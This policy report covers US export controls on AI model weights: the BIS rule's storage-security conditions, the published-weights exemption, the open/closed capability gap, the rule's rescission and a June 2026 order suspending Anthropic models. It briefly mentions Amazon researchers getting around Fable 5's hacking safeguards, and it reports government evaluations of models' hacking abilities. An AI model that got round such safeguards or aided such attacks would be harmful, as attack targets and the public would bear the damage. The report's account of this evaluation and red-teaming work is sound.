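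### Security conditions for stored weights

The security conditions come from three paragraphs of the rule's data centre guidelines. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to prepare for these conditions, longer than they had for the rest of the rule.

One paragraph sets general standards for the building and its computer systems. The data centre must meet security requirements equivalent to those for the U.S. government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor must confirm this every year. The rooms with the main servers can't have windows. The site needs either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

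A second paragraph, specific to AI, requires the weights to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation uses. The operator must also work out how much data each connection through which someone could reach the weights needs to send for its proper purpose, and stop it from sending more. If a connection is fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator must restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed programming interface.

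Transferring a two-terabyte weights file over six months requires an average rate of about 127 kilobytes a second. A service that answers thousands of users at once could easily exceed that rate, so many hosted services would need the stricter kind of interface.

Under the third paragraph, the operator must vet anyone who can enter the data centre unescorted. It should exclude people who have worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and look more closely at those who have worked for companies based there. It must also run a programme to detect insider threats.

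These measures could make theft considerably harder, but they were conditions for sending weights abroad. The control did not impose them on a company that kept its weights in the United States, so a thief could still target a poorly protected American server.

### Weights trained abroad

A developer could not avoid the control by training its model in another country. BIS had found that many foreign developers used chips made with U.S. technology, and it extended its authority to the models they trained. The *foreign direct product* rule for weights applied if a foreign developer trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips or servers subject to U.S. export rules. BIS treated the data centre as a plant, with this equipment as its "major components" and the weights as its product.

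Suppose a French company trains a closed model in France with 3 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia's advanced chips, and none of the exclusions applies. The weights are subject to U.S. export rules even though they have never been in the United States. The company needs a U.S. licence to send them to a Brazilian customer, and BIS will review the application with a presumption of denial. The company can send them to its own office in Germany under licence exception AIA if the storage there is secure enough.

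The French company could not remove the weights from U.S. control by moving them to other chips for a final round of fine-tuning, or by compressing them through quantisation, which stores each number less precisely. But like an American company, it could avoid the controls by publishing the weights, because the entry did not cover published weights.

BIS also warned U.S. cloud companies about foreign customers. If the American subsidiary of an Indian company rents U.S. servers to train a model above the threshold, giving it the finished weights inside the United States may not count as an export. The subsidiary could then send them to its parent in India without the required licence. BIS told cloud providers to treat such a customer as a *red flag*, ask whether it planned to export the model, and either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the red flag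 could be liable for helping to break the rules.

### Hosted access

Foreign users could still use even the most advanced closed models through apps and programming interfaces. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on this access. The bureau's strategy depended on where the weights and the large groups of chips used for training were physically located.

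This limited the commercial cost of the control, since most customers of closed developers never need a copy of the weights. BIS did not require developers to check what foreign users did with their access, so the rule itself did not address users who got dangerous help from a hosted model.

The data-centre guidelines took the same approach. Operators approved to receive large numbers of chips could offer hosted access to models or rent out computing power for running them. These services would be prohibited only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

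### Escaping the control by publishing

The exemption left a way around the control. The California company would need a licence to send its 2 × 10^26-operation model to one Brazilian firm, and would probably not get one. But it could post the weights on a public website without one, and anyone could then download them, including the Brazilian firm and people in China.

BIS deliberately excluded published weights from the entry in Note 1, and it added a clause at the end of the data-centre guidelines stating that nothing in them should apply to or prevent the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Without the clause, an operator that had promised to keep advanced weights only in secure facilities might have wondered whether it could still release a model. The clause applies only to the guidelines. The exclusion in Note 1 uses the ordinary definition of "published", which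 does not mention intention.

BIS's reasons for strict control apply even more strongly to publication, which lets everyone use a model permanently, including the terrorist groups BIS worried about. The risks it described therefore don't justify requiring a licence to send a dangerous model to one customer but not to publish it to the whole world. The exemption for published weights made sense only if nobody was about to publish such a model.

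Publishing a model's weights just to avoid paperwork would rarely be worthwhile. BIS described weights as perhaps the most valuable and closely guarded part of a model. A company that published them to win one foreign customer would also give them to its competitors, and could no longer charge much for exclusive access. Most leading closed developers would rather offer the Brazilian firm hosted access.

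A more realistic danger was that a developer would publish anyway, perhaps to weaken a rival or make its own technology the standard. Unlike someone publishing non-standard encryption, the developer would not have had to notify BIS.

One company's decision to publish could also remove export controls on other companies' weights. If a developer published a model with an open-model figure of 3 × 10^26, every closed model trained with fewer operations would no longer fall under the entry, because of Note 2. This follows from BIS's view that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model, but it lets a single release undo much of the control. Even a release by a thief might count, since the definition of "published" does not clearly require the owner's permission.

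A developer might publish a model and still keep its best version private. If the company released a base model with an open-model figure of 2 × 10^26 operations, Note 1 would let it add up to 5 × 10^25 operations of further training, keep the resulting weights secret and export them without a licence under 4E091. BIS designed this allowance for people adapting open-weight models to useful purposes, but Note 1 doesn't prevent the original developer from using it too. Further training on that scale could produce a much more capable model than the published one.

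The control could still have helped against theft. If the leading developers kept their models closed, as they had strong commercial reasons to do, the rule would have required better protection for copies stored abroad. Covering open weights too would have meant requiring permission to publish them, which would have harmed research much more and been much harder to defend legally.

BIS relied on monitoring to catch a dangerous open release before it happened. It could have acted quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to take public comments first. But the rule gave BIS no right to advance notice of a publication, so it might have learned of a release only after the weights were available to download.

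## How far behind closed systems are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are roughly four to eight months behind the best closed models on sale. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average delay at four months, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind.

BIS was therefore right in January 2025 that open-weight models were weaker than closed ones. They remain weaker, but they can still be very capable. When BIS issued its rule, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score of any model on sale on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. It scored 142.7. A year later, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2.

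### Operations, scores and months

People measure the gap by comparing the number of computing operations used in training, by comparing scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), or by working out how many months ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open one. These methods can produce very different results, even on the same day.

In summer 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, within the margin of error of Epoch AI's index. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September, the gap in scores jumped from about 2 points to almost 9. Measured in time, the gap was one day, because Llama had matched the best closed model the day before.

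### Why training operations became a poor guide

The table uses scores and estimates that Epoch AI published in May 2026. Epoch AI labels the operation counts for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative".

| Model | Weights | First released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
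| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly 1/86 of the training operations. Even if the Grok 4 estimate is ten times too high, Grok 4 still used more than eight times as many operations. If the GPT-5 estimate is right, GPT-5 fell below the 10^26 threshold in the BIS rule, unless data from other models raised its official count. The moving threshold in ECCN 4E091 had a similar weakness, since an open model trained with as few operations as Kimi K2.5 might not have raised it at all.

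Better designs explain part of this. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The larger of the two open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 117 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion for each token. The number of training operations depends on the weights in use, so a model of the same size that used all its weights would have needed about 23 times as many operations on the same data.

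Developers can also get better answers by having a model work longer on each question. On a 2025 mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at its low reasoning setting and 92.5% at its high setting, with the same weights and therefore the same number of training operations.

Extra training can also matter more than size. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the same design as its predecessor, and Z.ai attributes the model's improvement to more training in the final stages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026).

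Outsiders often cannot compare open and closed models by operation count. Epoch AI's database has no count for most leading closed models released since late 2025, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, because their developers do not disclose enough information. A company could still count its own operations for a licence application, but researchers cannot check whether open and closed models still differ in the way BIS described.

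### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's 2024 report put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task, as *Beyond the Binary* notes.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was much shorter, averaging 3.5 months with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. For each score that both open and closed models had reached, Epoch AI measured how much later the open models reached it. It counted an open model as caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

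The May 2026 estimate of a four-month, 8-point gap covers only 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the top closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results and required the open model to score higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the average delay rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright.

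Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the strict standard, but it probably had under the generous one, because the uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference between the two scores.

The 8-point gap also suggests a delay longer than four months. The best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months.

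The evidence that the gap has widened since October is weak, although Epoch AI describes it as slightly wider. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, and the newer estimate of four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval.

Epoch AI's newest estimates cover particular skills. *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts open models about seven months behind closed ones on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, in an estimate published in September 2026, and six to seven months behind in hacking ability, in an estimate published in October.

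### What CAISI found

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025, as President Trump's AI Action Plan instructed. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1.

CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, solved 56.2% of the tasks on a test of fixing software bugs, slightly more than DeepSeek V3.1 (54.8%) but less than OpenAI's GPT-5 (63.0%). The gap with GPT-5 was larger on one set of hacking challenges, where Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The difference in mathematics was small, and Kimi scored higher on one of the two tests, 93.1% to 91.8%.

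The eight-month estimate comes from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly private test) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Fixing software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
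| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Princeton mathematics competition | 96% | 95% | 96% |

To combine results like these, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a points scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Overall, V4 Pro was close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

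DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a delay of only about two months. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do more of this. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. (Some private tests may exaggerate it, because the testers rely on outside hosting companies that run the model badly. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud chips itself and reproduced DeepSeek's science score first.)

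CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the answer. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 results, he said "American AI dominates". However, CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has reached broadly similar conclusions about hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests.

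That model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. CAISI's estimates of the gap from May and July 2026 range from four to eight months, depending on the model and the skill.

### DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

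DeepSeek released R1 a week after BIS announced its rule. R1 was a reasoning model, one that wrote out long chains of working before answering. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first prominent model of this kind, four months earlier.

Epoch AI described DeepSeek's R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but it did not fully catch up with closed models. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index, almost level with o1.

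R1 came close to the best closed model that people could use at the time. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger model in December 2024, o3, which scored 147.3 and came out in April 2025.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot at first offered only hosted access. It later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

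On general tests, K3 came very close to the best closed models on sale. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked above both on a leaderboard for building web pages. Fable 5 had scored 60 on the same index in June. In Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

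Kimi K3's hacking results were much weaker. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two organizations tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

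The agencies also had the models attack a simulated company network. A complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

Commentators disagreed about whether K3 had changed the trend. Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, and that its results were about as expected for a model of its size. His reading fits the hacking results better, though they cover only one area.

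### gpt-oss and marginal risk

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The company's risk assessment closely resembles the marginal-risk test that NTIA had proposed a year earlier.

OpenAI compared the general ability of its gpt-oss models with that of three of its closed models. The larger gpt-oss model outscored o3-mini and approached o4-mini on the main tests, but usually scored below o3.

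OpenAI then tested gpt-oss-120b for dangerous abilities. The company's safety policy sets a "High" level for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and the ordinary version of the model did not reach it in any of the three. Because an attacker could retrain the model, OpenAI also fine-tuned private versions to be as dangerous as possible, one in biology and one in hacking. Neither reached "High", even with OpenAI's own training tools, which few attackers could match.

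Finally, OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with existing open-weight models to assess what its release would add. It ran its biology tests on several of these models, and on most tests at least one scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

This comparison was stricter on gpt-oss than it needed to be, because OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous with the ordinary versions of other companies' models. Fine-tuning those models in the same way might have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look even less important.

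OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models only in biology, so the conclusion about hacking depends only on the "High" threshold. OpenAI also set that threshold and judged its own model against it.

The assessment also shares the weakness of NTIA's test, which has no way to add up small increases in risk. Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months after gpt-oss, outscored it on seven of eight benchmarks in CAISI's tests. A developer assessing a new model in December 2025 could have compared it with Kimi and again found a small marginal risk.

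### Why a delay of a few months matters

The delay before open-weight models match closed ones gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models can find a certain kind of software flaw, their providers can watch for misuse and suspend accounts, and software companies can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use that ability without a provider supervising them. The delay also gives the government time to make policy, which NTIA calls a "policymaking runway", but four to eight months is a short time for that.

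Attackers do not need the best model in the world either. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This was the same model that Epoch AI had placed six to seven months behind on hacking. (Z.ai's own tests had shown it close to American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and the company delayed the weights by two weeks to strengthen safeguards.)

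The gap may be smaller in practice for someone planning an attack than the tests measured. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models' hacking ability without the filters that ordinary customers face. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal could find a less capable model more useful if the better one refuses to help.

### Closed models that the public cannot use

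Public comparisons can also understate the gap, because they mostly leave out closed models that developers have not released. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low. Companies hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI cannot score them without enough public test results.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives some idea of how much the gap widens when restricted models are counted, because it includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. On the browser attack test, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. GPT-5.5, the better of the two closed models on general sale in that comparison, scored 40.7%, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Including Mythos Preview widens the gap from 19 percentage points to 36.

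Companies that publish weights may also have better private models, but those are closed until someone releases the weights, so they don't narrow the gap.

The relevant gap depends on the policy. To judge the risk that criminals will misuse a new open-weight model, officials should compare it with what criminals can already get, including hosted models. To judge a control on closed weights, they also need to consider models that laboratories have not released. A thief who copied one of these could gain abilities well beyond anything on sale, even if open-weight models had nearly caught up with the closed models available to the public.

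## What happened to the weight control after May 2025?

BIS never enforced its control on closed weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, it announced that it would not enforce any part of the rule. On 19 November 2026 it rescinded the rule and removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for closed weights, from the Commerce Control List. In the 18 months between, sending the weights of a very large closed model abroad without a licence could still have been illegal, even though BIS was not enforcing the rule.

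### The May 2025 announcement

BIS gave its reasons for rescinding the rule in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It expected the rule to stifle innovation, burden companies with new requirements and damage relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

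The announcement did not mention model weights. The diplomatic complaint was mainly about chips, since the rule put quotas on most countries' imports of them. The complaint also partly applies to the weight control, because a French company could receive closed weights under the AIA licence exception and a Brazilian one could not. But BIS did not explain why licensing closed weights was a mistake, or answer its own earlier argument that every copy stored abroad made theft more likely.

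The order to enforcement officials still covered the whole rule. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), that included the entry for closed weights, the AIA exception, the red-flag guidance for cloud providers, and the rule that extended U.S. control to weights trained abroad on American chips.

In new guidance issued the same day, BIS said that an American might need a licence to help train a model for a company based in China if they knew that someone would use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The requirement depended on the customer and the use, so a plan to publish the finished weights would not have removed it. BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to its Entity List, which subjects them to extra export restrictions, for training such models even if they had broken no rule.

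### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which argued, much as NTIA had a year earlier, that open models free start-ups from depending on a closed provider, let users keep sensitive data in-house and make rigorous academic experiments possible. The plan also cited the "geostrategic value" of American open models becoming the standard for business and research around the world, though by 2026 many users were choosing Chinese ones. It left the decision to publish with the developer and called for the government to create a supportive environment.

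Most of what the plan told agencies to do for open models was about money and computing power:

- help create a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics could buy it without long contracts
- expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers, models and data
- write a new national strategy for AI research
- have NTIA bring companies and others together to help smaller businesses adopt open models

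None of this changed the export regulations. The plan proposed tighter export controls on chips and the equipment for making them, but it did not propose licences for weights. To protect closed models from theft, it recommended that security agencies work with developers. It also called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks but, like NTIA before it, did not specify what result would justify stopping an open release.

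Some of the work began as early as August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, to build fully open models for science. That is about 2% of what Meta alone had expected to spend on AI chips in 2024, enough for useful research models but not for many attempts to match the best closed ones. The foundation also started looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre for the research resource.

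The administration was also promoting exports of closed models. On the day the plan came out, President Trump ordered Commerce to set up a programme to sell complete packages of American AI abroad, including chips, models and software. A foreign government could buy hosted access without receiving the weights, but it would need a copy to run a closed model on its own servers. For the largest models, Commerce's regulations still required a licence or an exception to export that copy, so one part of the department was promoting sales that another part's rules might have forbidden.

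### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS promised a replacement rule when it announced the rescission. On 26 February 2026 the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS withdrew the rule about two weeks later, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

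According to the government's published agenda, BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the 2025 changes and create a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI securely abroad. The word "portions" leaves open whether the weight control would have survived. A framework for secure deployment could easily have kept some conditions on where companies store weights, since the 2025 rule's security conditions served the same purpose.

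BIS could have deleted the weight control in May 2025 with a short final rule, without first seeking public comment, so procedural requirements do not explain the long delay.

### GAO's decision

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement, which BIS had not sent to Congress or GAO, counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it through a special procedure.

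GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued on 12 May, treated the announcement as two separate actions. The planned rescission was not ready for review because Commerce had not finished the rulemaking. The web version of the press release "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said that Commerce had "initiated" one, and Commerce told GAO that it had only started the process. The order not to enforce the rule was already complete, since BIS had not issued it as a draft, asked for comments or described any later step that might change it.

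Commerce objected that the order was not a final agency action, citing a court test under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when someone can sue an agency, not when Congress can review its actions.

Commerce also argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The Act does exempt rules about an agency's own procedures, but only if they do not substantially affect outsiders. GAO compared the order with two of its earlier decisions:

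| Earlier action | What changed for outsiders | Exempt from the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The Education Department suspended penalties for missed student loan payments for 12 months | Payments stayed due, interest kept accruing, and penalties would return | Yes |
| The credit union regulator stopped requiring some credit unions to report income from overdraft fees | A reporting duty disappeared | No |

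GAO grouped the BIS order with the credit union case because exporters no longer had to worry about licences and BIS had no plan to start enforcing the rule later. Commerce had also weakened its argument that the policy was an internal matter by writing to GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

GAO found that the licence requirement remained legally in effect but had stopped working in practice. If the policy suspending the requirement could not take effect until Congress received it, the requirement had arguably never been suspended. The law firm Pillsbury reached roughly this conclusion and advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

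GAO could not order BIS to enforce anything, and the Act's limits on judicial review make it hard for anyone to enforce the submission requirement in court. The decision's main practical effect was to let Congress try to overturn the non-enforcement policy. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, a step that senators use to start the special procedure when an agency has not submitted a rule. A successful resolution would have cancelled the policy and stopped BIS from adopting one that was substantially the same, but it would have needed President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Even then, BIS would have kept its ordinary discretion over which exporters to pursue.

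### What the November 2026 rule removed

BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule published and effective on 19 November. In its summary, the agency says the change formalises the May 2025 announcement and notes that the old rule "has never been enforced". The summary gives no separate reason for dropping the control on weights.

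The summary does not mention ECCN 4E091 by number either, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does, and confirms that the entry is gone. The law firm writes that BIS removed "most" of the 2025 rule. Two parts survive: a licence exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of U.S. control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The similar provision for weights trained abroad applied only to weights in 4E091, so it no longer covers anything.

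Weights were a side issue in November, as they had been in May 2025. In its press release, BIS (2026) discussed only remote access to chips and servers, and added that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then the former chief executive of Nvidia.

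### The new controls on remote access to chips

Before this rule, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in a country such as Malaysia, and only the results of the calculations went to China.

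Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case. The requirement also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after it has received the chips. A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

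"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 AI chip is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If each one sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second, 760 chips would take more than eight years to reach the 10^26 operations in the old weight control. But they could perform the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 in about six months. The limit would prevent the largest training runs, but an efficient developer willing to wait could still train a fairly strong model. Splitting the chips between sites does not necessarily avoid the limit, because BIS counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one.

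The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Finally, the rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the strictest controls.

(The official text refers to "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order told agencies to change the term. The technology it covers is the same.)

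The regulations leave unclear whether hosted access to a model counts as an export. According to Wiley's account of the older advisory opinions, BIS has long held that no export takes place when a foreign user runs software on an American server, provided the user cannot download it and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. A person in Brazil typing questions to a model in California fits that description. The November rule keeps this position but narrows it for computing power. A developer that runs its model in an overseas data centre and has very large Chinese customers should be more careful, because the new control covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which might include selling a model's answers in bulk.

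### What bound a developer of closed weights

The California company from the earlier examples wants to send the weights of its closed model to an unrelated Brazilian firm. The model was trained from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no open-weight model is advanced enough to exempt it from the control.

| Period | Did 4E091 require a licence? | Would BIS enforce that? | Could the company publish the weights instead? |
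|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | Not yet, because compliance was not due | No | Yes |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Yes, with a presumption of denial | BIS said it would not | Yes |
| From 19 November 2026 | No | There is nothing to enforce | Yes |

Other controls applied throughout. The company could not knowingly send the weights to someone who would use them for weapons of mass destruction, and it still had to check sanctions and lists of restricted parties. But the 2025 rule's detailed security conditions for overseas data centres had no practical force, because BIS stopped enforcing the rule eight months before those conditions were due to apply in January 2026.

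The control may have applied to an actual model for the first time during the middle period. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was well above the threshold, and the open-weight models of the time had been trained with far too little computation to exempt it.

A developer who exported covered weights in that period still faces some legal risk. The government has five years to bring a case, so it could bring one over a June 2025 export until June 2030, during the next presidency. Pillsbury also points to General Prohibition 10, which bars people from dealing in an item they know was exported illegally. That could affect a foreign company still storing the weights. Rescinding the rule does not automatically erase earlier violations. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution under a wartime price regulation that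 the government had since revoked.

The risk is probably small, because a company could show that it relied on a public statement by the head of BIS, and a court would be reluctant to punish it for that. Pillsbury also thinks companies could argue that they relied on the press release.

The removal of 4E091 leaves an odd gap between the controls on chips and those on models. An overseas data centre may now need a licence to keep renting 800 advanced chips to a Chinese company that wants to train its own model. If no other entry covers the weights, an American developer would not need a licence to sell the same company a finished model trained on far more chips, provided that the buyer and the intended use raised no separate problem. Leading developers have strong commercial reasons not to make that sale. The government can also restrict a particular company without adding its product to the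 control list, as Commerce did to Anthropic by letter in June 2026.

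## What happened when export controls were applied to closed models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest closed models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce restored access for selected American organisations on 26 June and withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June.

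According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the June 2026 order was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order covered hosted access, which the January 2025 rule had deliberately left unrestricted, and Commerce's legal authority to do this is doubtful.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before the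 launch and approved it.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

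Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. The immediate cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed the control only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

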